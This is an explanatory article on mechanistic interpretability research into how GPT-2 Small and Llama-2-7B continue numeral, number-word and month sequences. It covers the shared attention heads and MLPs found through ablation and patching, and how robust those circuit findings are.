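# Lan and Barez on shared circuits for continuing sequences in language models

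## What did the paper ask, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2024), by Michael Lan, Philip Torr and Fazl Barez, is a paper in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour, and how. Lan and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model uses the same internal parts to continue three kinds of sequence. Given "1 2 3", a model continues with "4"; given "one two three", with "four"; and given "January February March", with "April". All three sequences map onto 1, 2, 3, since March is the third month just as "three" is the third number word. A model could therefore use one mechanism that finds a place in an order and moves one step along, or it could store three unrelated lists.

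Lan and Barez found that OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and Meta's Llama-2-7B each use a common set of parts across sequence tasks to detect sequence members and predict the next one. The tasks share those parts, but their full circuits are not identical.

Lan and Barez's safety motive concerns model editing, which means altering parts of a trained model to correct or remove one ability. If another ability depends on the same parts, the edit may damage it too, so it helps to know beforehand which parts the abilities share.

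### Tokens, heads and circuits

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a numeral. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. A model that correctly continues "1 2 3" gives "4" the highest logit.

Both models are transformers, the standard design for language models. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP, a feed-forward block. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. Each head and MLP takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so components in later layers can use what components in earlier layers added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits. Researchers can also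 do this conversion after each layer to see the model's prediction so far, a method called the logit lens.

An attention head moves information between token positions, and its work has two halves. The query-key half determines where the information comes from: it compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and gives each a weight, with the weights summing to 1. The output-value half determines what the head moves: it multiplies each source vector by a fixed matrix and adds the weighted results to the stream at the current position. Leaving out normalisation, the output of a head at position $t$ is

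$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the vector at position $s$, $A_{t,s}$ is the weight from the query-key half and $W_{OV}$ is the output-value matrix. In "1 2 3", for instance, a head could put most of its weight on "3" and write a vector that raises the logit of "4". Heads go by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.1 is head 1 in layer 9.

An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, without moving information between positions. It can apply non-linear transformations, which a head's fixed matrix cannot. "MLP 9" is the MLP in layer 9.

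A circuit is a subset of these components, with the connections between them, that is enough to perform a given task. A sub-circuit is part of a circuit, and the relevant one here is the part shared by the circuits for several tasks.

### Removing and swapping parts

To find a circuit, researchers interfere with the model and measure what happens to its answer. The usual measure is the logit difference. For "1 2 3" it is the logit of "4" minus the logit of "3", the last member of the sequence. Both tokens are numerals, so a component that merely raises all numerals equally has no effect on the measure. What remains is the preference for the next member over a repeat of the last one. (A component can also improve the measure by pushing "3" down, without doing anything for "4".)

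Ablation means replacing a component's output to see what the model can no longer do. The crudest replacement is zero, but later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant, so removing it can do damage unrelated to the task. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the output with its average over many corrupted prompts, such as "8 1 4" in place of "1 2 3". The corrupted prompts also consist of three numerals, so the average still carries the information that numerals are present, but not that they are in order. Averaging also keeps the details of any single prompt, such as the 4 in "8 1 4", from having much effect.

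To test a whole candidate circuit, the experimenter ablates everything outside it. The performance score is the ablated model's logit difference as a percentage of the intact model's. If the difference is 5 in the intact model and 4 after ablation, the score is 80%.

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run, whereas mean ablation replaces it with an average. Commonly, the experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt but substitutes one component's output from the run on "1 2 3". If the logit difference recovers, that component carries information the task needs. On a normalised scale, 0 means none of the logit difference was restored and 1 means all of it was. A negative score means the component's output from the "1 2 3" run reduces the logit difference further.

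Unlike the previous two methods, path patching shows which later component uses a signal, because it replaces only what one component sends to another. To test whether head 9.1 depends on an earlier head, the experimenter runs the model on "1 2 3" but gives 9.1 alone the signal that the earlier head produced on "8 1 4". If the logit difference drops sharply, the connection matters.

### The study that set the pattern

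Path patching and much of the rest of this toolkit come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023. The paper's task was indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 Small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

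Wang and colleagues traced the answer backwards from the logits and arrived at 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three classes do most of the work:

1. Duplicate Token Heads mark that "John" has already occurred.
2. S-Inhibition Heads use that signal to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name Mover Heads attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues then judged the circuit by three criteria. It should perform the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), contain every component that the model uses for the task (completeness), and contain none that the task does not need (minimality). The circuit did much better than a naive alternative but failed the most demanding tests. When they ablated the Name Mover Heads, other heads that normally do not move the name began to do so. In any ablation study, a small drop in performance can therefore mean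 that a component is unimportant or that it has a backup.

IOI remains a standard test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) recently used it to study GPT-2 Small. Heads can solve IOI by copying "Mary" from the prompt, and Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact. Sequence continuation takes more than copying, because the answer to "1 2 3" is not in the prompt and some component has to turn a "3" into a "4".

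### Problem 2.2 and the hackathon

The question about sequences comes from a long list of open problems in interpretability that the researcher Neel Nanda compiled. Problem 2.2 in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, an index to that list, is to explain how models continue sequences that are common in natural language, with "1 2 3 4" and the days of the week as examples.

*One is 1* (2023), by Mikhail L, Neel Nanda and colleagues, took up the problem at Alignment Jam #10, a hackathon run by Apart Research. The report also names Esben Kran and Fazl Barez. Mikhail L is very probably Michael Lan, though this is an inference. The project site wlg1 doesn't name its owner, but it lists both the hackathon report and the first version of the sequence paper as the owner's work. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) keep the code for *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across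 Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* under the same GitHub account.

Lan and Barez asked whether language models contain general, "primordial" circuits that combine with extra components to form more specific ones. They compared five kinds of sequence in GPT-2 Small, using activation patching to score every attention head.

| Sequence | Highest positive patching scores | Heads in its top ten but not in that for numerals |
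|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 9.1 (0.21), 7.10 (0.06), 10.7 (0.04) | – |
| Number words | 9.1 (0.30), 0.1 (0.05), 8.8 (0.05) | 0.3 |
| Months | 9.1 (0.24), 7.10 (0.05), 0.1 (0.05) | 0.3, 5.1 |
| Days of the week | 9.1 (0.29), 8.11 (0.15), 0.1 (0.13) | 5.1, 6.9 |
| Alphabet | 10.7 (0.73), 9.1 (0.72), 11.10 (0.47) | six heads |

Head 9.1 came first for four of the five and a close second for the alphabet, which otherwise differed most. The alphabet is also the weakest test, because GPT-2 Small completes few letter sequences correctly and L and colleagues had only seven prompts for it. Wang and colleagues had found that the alphabet's other two leading heads, 10.7 and 11.10, make the model less likely to predict the name they attend to. If they do the same with letters, their high scores may come from suppressing the last letter, not from identifying the next one.

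Some heads had negative scores. For numerals, head 7.11 scored -0.08 and head 4.4 scored -0.06, so restoring their normal output made the answer slightly worse. These heads may still help with the task at earlier positions, because the scores measure only what a head does at the final position. Lan and Barez corrupted "1 2 3 4" into "1 2 3 3", which changes only the last token. In GPT-2, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so everything the model computes at the first three positions is the same in both runs, and patching there changes nothing.

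Other evidence also pointed to layer 9. Patching whole layers gave the highest values there, up to about 0.6 for the MLPs and 0.2 for attention, and the logit lens showed the correct answer appearing at the same depth. Given a numeral, head 9.1 often wrote the next number or a higher one, so Lan and colleagues suspected that it was a "next" head, taking the place of the copying heads in the IOI circuit. But a cut-down model with only head 9.1 or only MLP 9 could not continue sequences.

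To test a circuit, they kept the ten heads with the highest positive scores on numerals, mean-ablated all the others, and ran three kinds of sequence through the resulting model. On numerals, the logit difference was 3.02, or 65% of the intact model's 4.62. The share was 88% for both number words and months, so heads chosen for numerals kept a larger share on the two tasks they were not chosen for. With only head 9.1 left, the figures were 33% for numerals, 62% for number words and 61% for months. Twenty randomly chosen circuits did far worse on average than the ten heads.

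L and colleagues warned against reading these percentages as good evidence for a shared circuit. For numerals, they had taken the averages used in the ablation from sequences between 11 and 20, which also go up by one, so the ablation left in some of the information about order that it should have removed. Taking the averages from prompts like "8 1 4", which have no order, fixes this problem. They also had too few samples for number words and months, and they reported as a negative result that they had not found an entire circuit with good faithfulness. Only the overlap in the head rankings still stands, and Nanda's spreadsheet accordingly lists the report as "preliminary work", beside research on heads that output the next member of a sequence.

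### From preprint to conference paper

Lan and Barez released the first version of the paper in November 2023 as *Locating Cross-Task Sequence Continuation Circuits in Transformers*. They dropped the days of the week and the alphabet and kept numerals, number words and months. Versions with new titles followed in January and February 2024, still with two authors and only GPT-2 Small. The version with the final title added Torr as an author and Llama-2-7B as a second model. Lan and colleagues also added tests on other prompts, including Spanish number words and months, sequences that advance by more than one, and word problems. They presented this version in Miami in November 2024 at EMNLP, a leading natural language processing conference.

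## How much do the circuits for numerals, number words and months share in GPT-2 Small?

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, so 156 components could belong to a circuit. For *Discovering and Interpreting Shared Components for Sequence Continuation Tasks*, Lan and Barez (2023) wrote 1,536 prompts for each of the three tasks to find out which components each task needs. The final version of the paper reports the same head measurements.

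Each prompt places a sequence inside a run of short sentences. A months prompt might begin "Kyle born in February. Anthony born in March", continue through April and May, and end with "Madison born in", where the right answer is "June". Leaving out "was" saved memory and made little difference to the predictions. The model has to pick out the sequence members from the surrounding words, which it doesn't have to do for a bare "1 2 3 4". Lan and Barez used three templates, about people being born, items being lost and items being done, and filled them from lists of 136 names and 100 items. They used the same names and items for all three tasks and changed only the sequence members, such as "February" to "2", so differences between the circuits can't come from the wording.

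The values run from 1 to 12 in every task because there are only twelve months. Each prompt contains four members of a sequence, so there are only eight possible sequences, from "1 2 3 4" to "8 9 10 11". The 1,536 prompts vary mostly in their names and items. (The appendix gives 1,024 prompts per template, which would make 3,072 in total; 512 per template would match the 1,536.) Lan and Barez kept a set of names and items only if, for every sequence, the model gave the correct next member at least twice the probability of the wrong answer. The circuits therefore describe how the model handles prompts it gets right.

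### Pruning one component at a time

The search starts with the whole model as the candidate circuit and removes whatever the task can do without:

1. In the backward sweep, go from the last layer to the first, trying the MLP in each layer and then each head. To try a component, mean-ablate it together with everything removed so far. If the performance score falls below 80%, keep the component. Otherwise remove it.
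2. In the forward sweep, go from the first layer to the last, this time trying the heads before the MLP.
3. Repeat both sweeps until a sweep removes nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model's logit difference is 5.0 and the removals so far have lowered it to 4.3, or 86% of the original. Ablating head A as well lowers it to 4.1, or 82%, so head A is removed. Ablating head B next would lower it by another 0.15 to 3.95, or 79%, so head B is kept.

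In the reverse order, ablating head B gives 4.15, or 83%, so head B is removed. Ablating head A as well lowers the score to 79%, so head A is kept. The order of testing therefore determines which of the two heads is kept in the same model.

Path patching comes after the sweeps because there are far more connections than components, and removing most heads first leaves few connections to test. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counted 32,491 possible connections in GPT-2 Small when each head has separate query, key and value inputs. Lan and Barez worked back from the last layer, took each surviving component as a receiver, and patched the signal from one earlier component at a time. They kept a connection if patching it pushed the score below 80%, then dropped any component that had no connections left. The whole procedure took one to two hours per task on a single GPU.

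A single decision in the search can change which heads the months circuit includes. The search narrowly removed MLP 11, without which the otherwise intact model loses 19.50% of its months performance. When Lan and Barez reran the search with MLP 11 kept in, they got 11 heads instead of 13, and only nine heads appear in both versions.

### Eight heads in all three circuits

To see how much each head matters, Lan and Barez removed the heads from the finished circuits one at a time. Five heads had an average drop of more than 20%:

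| Circuit and task | Without 0.1 | Without 4.4 | Without 7.11 | Without 9.1 | Without 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 44.29% | 33.19% | 41.64% | 34.94% | 27.83% |
| Number words | 78.74% | 34.11% | 44.78% | 27.74% | 18.65% |
| Months | 52.10% | 73.16% | 45.37% | 43.03% | not in the circuit |

Lan and Barez chose 20% because of the 80% threshold. In many removal orders, the search can't discard a component whose removal lowers performance by that much unless something else compensates.

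The appendix lists the drop for every head in every circuit, so the overlap can be counted. The numerals circuit has 14 heads, the number words circuit has 19, and the months circuit has 13. Eight heads are in all three: 0.1, 4.4, 6.1, 6.6, 6.10, 7.11, 8.8 and 9.1. The last column of the table below gives the average overlap between random sets of the same sizes drawn from the model's 144 heads.

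| Circuits compared | Heads in common | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals and number words | 13 | 1.8 |
| Numerals and months | 8 | 1.3 |
| Number words and months | 10 | 1.7 |
| All three | 8 | 0.2 |

Only one head of the numerals circuit, 5.0, is missing from the number words circuit. The months circuit overlaps less with these two, but all three contain the four most important heads, those with the largest average drops. No head that belongs to just one circuit has a drop above 13.1%. Using the version of the months circuit that keeps MLP 11 doesn't change this result, since the same eight heads remain and 4.10 is added.

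### Running each circuit on the other tasks

Two circuits can have heads in common and still not be interchangeable. Lan and Barez tested this by keeping only the components of one task's circuit and running all three tasks through what was left. The rows below are the circuits and the columns the tasks. (The paper's caption has this the wrong way round.)

| Circuit kept | Numerals task | Number words task | Months task |
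|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81.01% | 48.41% | 113.52% |
| Number words | 87.35% | 81.11% | 103.64% |
| Months | 43.74% | 32.36% | 80.30% |
| IOI | -6.70% | -15.82% | -9.20% |

Each circuit scores just over 80% on its own task because the search stops there. Performance across tasks is asymmetric. The numerals circuit outperforms the intact model on months, whereas the months circuit keeps less than half of the intact model's performance on numerals.

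A score above 100% is possible because some components work against the right answer. If the intact model's logit difference is 5, and a component outside the circuit lowers it by 1, then ablating that component can raise the difference to 6, a score of 120%. In GPT-2 Small, removing MLP 5 alone from the intact model raises the months score by 6.42%. Under Wang and colleagues' faithfulness criterion, a score of 113.52% departs from the model just as a score below 100% would. Lan and Barez also overstate their result when they say that every sequence circuit beats the intact model on months, since the months circuit itself scores 80.30%.

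Much of the asymmetry probably comes from some tasks needing more components than others. The numerals circuit contains the four heads that the months task depends on most. The months circuit lacks MLP 11 and six heads of the numerals circuit, including head 1.5, whose removal lowers performance on the numerals task by 27.83%. Similarly, the numerals circuit lacks six heads of the number words circuit and scores only 48.41% on the number words task.

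The months column also shows that a component missing from a circuit may still help with the task, because the search removes anything the months task can lose while staying above 80%. Some of the extra heads in the numerals circuit may well help with months, in which case the count of eight understates how much the tasks share.

### Is the common part specific to sequences?

The IOI row is meant to show that an arbitrary circuit can't do these tasks. The negative scores mean that the ablated model ranks the last member above the next one, even though Lan and Barez left all the MLPs in. But this is a weak control, because the IOI circuit includes head 0.1 but lacks heads 4.4, 7.11, 9.1 and 1.5, and the drops already show that performance falls sharply without those four. A harder test would keep the important heads and replace the rest of the circuit with random heads.

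Counting heads gives a more useful comparison with IOI. Of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, two are in the numerals circuit, four in the number words circuit and two in the months circuit. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 2.5, 3.4 and 2.3. The sequence circuits therefore overlap heavily with each other, but their overlap with a circuit for an unrelated task in the same model is about what chance would produce. The searches were different, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that, apart from head 0.1, most of the eight common heads aren't needed for every task.

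Circuits for unrelated tasks often overlap. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, in five newer models. With one of their two extraction methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, meaning that 56% of the components in at least one of the two circuits were in both. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Li and Subramani list Lan and Barez's paper among several that treat shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm without checking whether every task needs those components.

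The objection is stronger for the MLPs than for the heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were MLPs. Finding the same MLPs in the numerals and months circuits is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism for sequences.

Lan and Barez also looked at decreasing sequences, the alphabet and "greater-than" tasks, where any sufficiently large number is correct. They found some overlap with the three main tasks but more differences, though they give no figures. This counts against the idea that all circuits in GPT-2 Small look alike, but it also means that the three main tasks were included partly because they overlap. The alphabet has a fixed order like the months, so a general mechanism for ordered sequences should cover it too.

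Less similar tasks can have even more in common. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI with Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium. The Colored Objects prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one, and the model has to copy the right colour word. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 (78%) were the same for both tasks. That percentage depends on their decision to count only the top 2% of heads, and they say they have no exact way of measuring overlap. The 78% isn't directly comparable with the eight heads here.

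A repair experiment strengthens their case. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads from the IOI circuit were active here too, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours: three inhibition heads and one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The copying heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

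Knowledge of one circuit therefore let them fix the other, which is more than an overlap count can show. Lan and Barez describe a comparable test for sequences but leave it to future work. The test is to edit a component so that the model outputs the previous number, then check whether it also outputs the previous month.

The overlap between two circuits can be a poor guide to whether one can do the other's task. In *Circuit Compositions* (2025), Mondorf, Wold and Plank trained a small transformer on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, and found a circuit for each. The circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols had an overlap of 0.42, one of the highest in the study, but the reversal circuit got only 1% of the swapping examples right, and the swapping circuit got 27% of the reversals right. The circuits for repeating and copying a string overlapped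 less, at 0.27, but the repetition circuit copied correctly 90% of the time, while the copying circuit got none of the repetition examples right. Numerals and months show the same kind of asymmetry, which is why the cross-task scores are better evidence of a common mechanism than the number of shared heads.

### Would another search find the same circuits?

Lan and Barez acknowledge that their circuits aren't unique, since several slightly different ones perform about equally well on the same task. So they focus on the most important heads, which they report finding in most circuits regardless of method, metric or dataset. They also tried other corrupted prompts, such as repeats and permutations, and the most important components stayed the same. They give no numbers for these checks.

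Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) later found, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, that scores can change a lot with seemingly minor details of the ablation. One such detail is the choice of replacement value, which Lan and Barez describe inconsistently. They call the search mean ablation but the cross-task test resampling ablation, which normally means taking the replacement from a sampled corrupted prompt instead of an average. The two methods can give different scores, so a gap of a few points in the cross-task table, such as 81.01% against 87.35%, doesn't mean much. The gap between 113.52% and 43.74% is harder to attribute to the ablation method.

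Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small under 15,840 combinations of published settings, including the ablation, the metric and the search method. Fewer than half of the combinations produced a circuit under the study's rules, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. At a fixed size, however, the circuits agreed more than random ones did on which layers mattered. Li and Subramani compared components and found that two extraction methods applied to the same task gave an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 that one method gave for two different tasks. An overlap between tasks is therefore informative only if the same method produced both circuits, as it did in Lan and Barez's paper.

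The circuits may still have a stable core, with only the less important heads varying. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits in GPT-2 Small are unstable even with exact interventions, but raised the possibility that a measure weighted by importance would reveal a stable core. The two months circuits are consistent with this, since they share all four of the most important heads and the heads that differ have drops of at most 13%. But this is only one comparison, and both circuits came from the same prompts and the same algorithm.

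Searches that remove one head at a time are especially likely to miss backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well single ablations identify the known backup heads for IOI in GPT-2 Small. They scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Testing heads after removing others scored at least 0.94. The pruning sweeps partly avoid this problem because they test each component with all earlier removals still in place. But if a sweep removes a main head first, it will then keep the backup, so two tasks that use the same main head could end up with different circuits.

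The measured overlap may also depend on the prompts. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), rephrasing the same input can produce a substantially different circuit. All three of Lan and Barez's templates consist of a noun and a verb followed by "in" and a sequence member, so some of the heads common to the circuits may be included because they track the repeating sentence pattern.

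The cross-task scores also test only the components, not the connections between them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components, rather than only those the search selected, can inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The table above therefore gives little evidence about whether the connections in Lan and Barez's diagrams are enough for the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits with different connections often did the same computation, since each worked on the others' inputs. By that standard, the numerals circuit passes on months, but the months circuit fails on numerals.

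Each head is either in a sequence circuit at every token position or not in it at all. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, showed that a connection can help at one position and hurt at another, so that its total score is close to zero. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, allowing such cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% between different samples of the data. Lan and Barez replaced outputs instead of adding up scores, but opposite effects can cancel with that method too. Two tasks could also need head 4.4 at different positions, and it would still be included as shared in the count of eight. All the prompts within a task have the same number of tokens, so repeating the search position by position would be straightforward.

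## What does each shared part do?

One of the prompts begins "Anne born in 2. Chelsea born in 3", goes on to 4 and 5 with other names, and ends with "Elizabeth born in". GPT-2 Small continues it with "6". Lan and colleagues propose that the components common to the circuits do this in four steps:

1. Heads 1.5 and 4.4 attend from each numeral to earlier numerals, and so detect that these tokens belong to a sequence.
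2. Head 7.11 carries this information to the final "in", where the model has to make its prediction.
3. Head 9.1 attends from the final "in" to "5", the latest member, and raises the score of its successor.
4. MLP 9 does most of the work of turning "5" into "6".

Path patching gives some support to the order of the steps, because it showed connections from heads 1.5 and 4.4 to 7.11, and from 4.4 and 7.11 to 9.1. A connection shows that a signal matters but not what it contains, so the labels need other evidence.

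Head 0.1 is missing from the list, although removing it from the circuits reduces their performance the most on average. Wang and colleagues had already classified it as a Duplicate Token Head, and Lan and colleagues found nothing in its behaviour specific to sequence members. Every prompt repeats "born in" or a similar phrase, so 0.1 probably detects repetition in general.

### Detecting a sequence

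Heads 1.5 and 4.4 might respond to the order of the tokens or only to their type. To find out which, Lan and colleagues wrote prompts with months in calendar order and numerals in random order. In head 1.5, months attended to months and numerals to numerals. In head 4.4, months attended to months, but numerals didn't attend to numerals. When both the months and the numerals were in order, each attended to its own type in head 4.4 as well. Names did not attend to names in either head, so neither head matches every type of similar token.

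Order therefore affects head 4.4, at least for numerals. Lan and colleagues don't report the reverse test on GPT-2 Small, with the months scrambled and the numerals in order, so the head might attend from month to month regardless of their order. The months circuit depends on head 4.4 more than the other circuits do.

How strongly a head attends is a poor guide to its importance. Head 4.4 attends more strongly between numerals than between number words, which Lan and colleagues take as a sign that it matters more for numerals. But removing it from the circuits lowers performance by about the same amount on both tasks, and removing it from the intact model lowers performance more on number words (52.08%) than on numerals (13.10%).

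The label for head 7.11 is the least certain. At most positions this head attends to the previous token. At the final token it attends to several sequence members, recent ones more than early ones. Lan and colleagues suggest that it may be putting the members in order or tracking the sentence pattern, in which a member follows every "in". All their prompts have such a pattern, so we can't tell which it is from the attention alone. The hackathon's slightly negative score for 7.11 at the final position doesn't support the label either, although those prompts had no words between the numerals.

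### Head 9.1 and the months puzzle

From the final token, head 9.1 attends strongly only to the latest member. To find out what it writes there, Lan and colleagues computed a successor score. They took the residual stream after the first MLP for a numeral $I$, multiplied it by the head's output-value matrix, and converted the result into logits. Leaving out normalisation, the logits are

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, x_I$$

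where $x_I$ is the vector for the numeral and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the stream into token scores. The head succeeds on $I$ if $I+1$ is among the five highest-scoring tokens. For numerals from 1 to 97, head 9.1 succeeded 87.37% of the time, against 3.29% for the average head. For number words it scored 90.63%, against an average of 2.97%. Given "78", its top three tokens were "79", "80" and "81".

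The top-five test is lenient. The same head scored 59% on copying the numeral itself, so for many inputs both the numeral and its successor were in the top five. The vector $x_I$ also comes from the first layer, whereas in a real prompt head 9.1 receives a stream that nine layers have already changed. The score therefore measures what the head's weights tend to do with a number, which may differ from what the head does in the "Anne born in 2" prompt.

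Months don't fit the pattern. Given "August", head 9.1 produced "ighth" (a piece of "eighth"), "eighth" and "ninth" as its top three tokens, not "September". Given "February", it produced "third". No other head in the model ever produced the next rank for a month, and head 9.1 did so 31.25% of the time. It seems to process August as number eight and drop the information that it is a month.

Yet removing head 9.1 from the intact model lowers performance on months by 44.01%, a larger drop than on either of the other tasks. This may be because a later component turns "ninth" into "September". MLP 9 is the obvious candidate because it comes directly after the head, but Lan and colleagues did not test this.

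### Successor heads in other models

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, independently found heads like 9.1 in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran a similar test but compared the successor only with other tokens of the same kind, so 9.1 would pass on "August" if "September" scored higher than the other eleven months, even if "ninth" scored higher still. To count as a successor head, a head has to pass for more than half the tokens in a set that includes numbers, number words, months, days and letters. GPT-2 Large has no such head. If it can still continue sequences, as the much smaller GPT-2 Small can, then a model doesn't need a successor head to do so.

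Gould and colleagues also studied the input to the successor head in Pythia-1.4B. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few directions chosen out of a large set, on the vectors after the first MLP. Ten of the directions, the "mod-10 features", corresponded to the last digit of a number. The direction for 2, for example, was present in "2", "32", "172", "twelve", "second" and "February". When they subtracted the direction for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the direction for 7, the successor head produced "eighth".

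Such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, counting only edits that raised the last digit. They failed for days and letters. The first and eleventh months both have numbers ending in 1, and the direction for 1 behaved like November instead of January. So the features explain part of how the head counts, and less for months than for numerals.

The successor head in Pythia-1.4B also made the kind of mistake that head 9.1 makes with August. Gould and colleagues combined the number in "III" with the word type of "one", so the head should have produced "four". It produced "fourth" instead, which has the right number but the wrong form.

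Lan and colleagues argue that a successor head isn't enough to continue a sequence. A head that always turns "5" into "6" would also do so after "3 1 5", so other components must determine whether counting is appropriate. The hackathon result supports this, since a model cut down to head 9.1 could not continue sequences.

Gould and colleagues have strong evidence that the successor head matters. In all 64 numbered-list prompts they collected, it made a larger direct contribution to the right answer than any other head. But they compared it only with other heads, so an MLP could have contributed more. The head also has other uses, such as completing acronyms, so the name "successor head" describes only part of what it does.

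### MLP 9 and the switch to the next member

The evidence for MLP 9 comes mainly from the logit lens. For the "Anne born in 2" prompt, the model's best guesses after each layer were:

| After layer | Three highest-scoring tokens | What the top token is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | words such as "the" and "order" | not a number |
| 5 | 18, 3, 2 | a number from outside the prompt |
| 6 | 5, 3, 2 | the last member |
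| 7 | 3, 5, 2 | an earlier member |
| 8 | 5, 6, 4 | the last member |
| 9 | 6, 5, 7 | the next member |
| 10 | 6, 7, 8 | the next member |
| 11 | 6, 7, 1 | the next member |

The model switches from the last member of the sequence to the next one between layers 8 and 9. Lan and colleagues found this switch in 99.67% of prompts with numerals, 90.89% of those with number words and 97.33% of those with months.

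The exceptions mostly involve a few answers. With numerals, the model sometimes predicted "5" or "7" correctly as early as layer 8. The same happened with "seven" among the number words and "September" among the months. When the answer was "ten", the model predicted the numeral "10" after layer 9 and the word "ten" only after layer 10. Lan and colleagues conclude from such cases that MLP 9 does more than store the next members of sequences, and that several components probably work together to produce them.

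The switch may not be due to MLP 9, because head 9.1 is in the same layer and acts before the MLP. Readings after layers 8 and 9 can't separate their effects, but a reading between the layer's heads and its MLP could. The change is also less sudden than it looks from the percentages, since "6" was already in second place after layer 8. For the bare sequence "May June July August", "September" ranked first after layer 6, was overtaken by "December" and then "August", and returned to first place after layer 9.

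Ablation gives separate evidence. Lan and colleagues write in the main text that removing MLP 9 lowers performance by more than 90%, but the drops in the appendix table are 71.33% for numerals, 84.10% for number words and 83.97% for months. These are the largest drops for any MLP except MLP 0. Removing MLP 0 lowers performance by 62.58%, 95.98% and 84.80% on the same three tasks. Lan and colleagues think MLP 0 acts as a further step in encoding each token, which any task would need. A large drop alone therefore can't show that MLP 9 does the counting.

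### Removing heads from the intact model

The circuits contain only what survived pruning. Lan and colleagues also removed each important head from the intact model, and some of the drops changed a great deal:

| Task | Without 0.1 | Without 1.5 | Without 4.4 | Without 7.11 | Without 9.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 4.60% | 14.30% | 13.10% | 47.21% | 8.78% |
| Number words | 91.90% | 38.03% | 52.08% | 61.51% | 29.93% |
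| Months | 29.89% | 13.15% | 54.40% | 46.63% | 44.01% |

The intact model hardly needs head 9.1 for numerals. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model has backup paths for this task. They also raise the possibility that heads such as 9.1 are the backups and matter only when other components are removed. Either way, MLP 9 can't move the "5" from an earlier position, so some other head must be able to move it to the final token.

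Backup paths should make the drops smaller in the intact model than in a circuit, because pruning removes the backups. On numerals, this holds for four of the five heads, all but 7.11. On number words, removing any of the five heads causes a larger drop in the intact model. Backups may explain the results on numerals, but something else must affect the results on number words. Perhaps some of the pruned components push towards wrong answers when one of these heads is missing.

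Of the five, the intact model depends most consistently on head 7.11, which has the vaguest label. It is the only one whose removal lowers performance by more than 40% on every task.

Attention patterns can be a very poor guide to which heads a model relies on for a task. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models with about a billion active parameters each on sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers. In each model, Xu picked the five heads whose attention looked most like a successor head's. Ablating them in OLMoE 1B-7B lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, from 76.3%, while ablating the heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 57.6 points. In OLMo 1B, ablating the five heads lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, but ablating random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 on average.

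Lan and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they used ablation to choose the heads and looked at attention only afterwards. The ablations show that the heads in their circuits matter to the tasks, but the attention patterns don't show what heads 1.5, 4.4 and 7.11 contribute.

### The greater-than circuit

A different task in the same model gives better evidence of what head 9.1 and MLP 9 each do. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any later year is a valid answer. Using path patching, they found a circuit of seven heads and MLPs 8 to 11, in which MLP 9 relies on head 9.1. When they ran the rest of the model on prompts whose start year ended in "01", the circuit kept 89.5% of the original performance.

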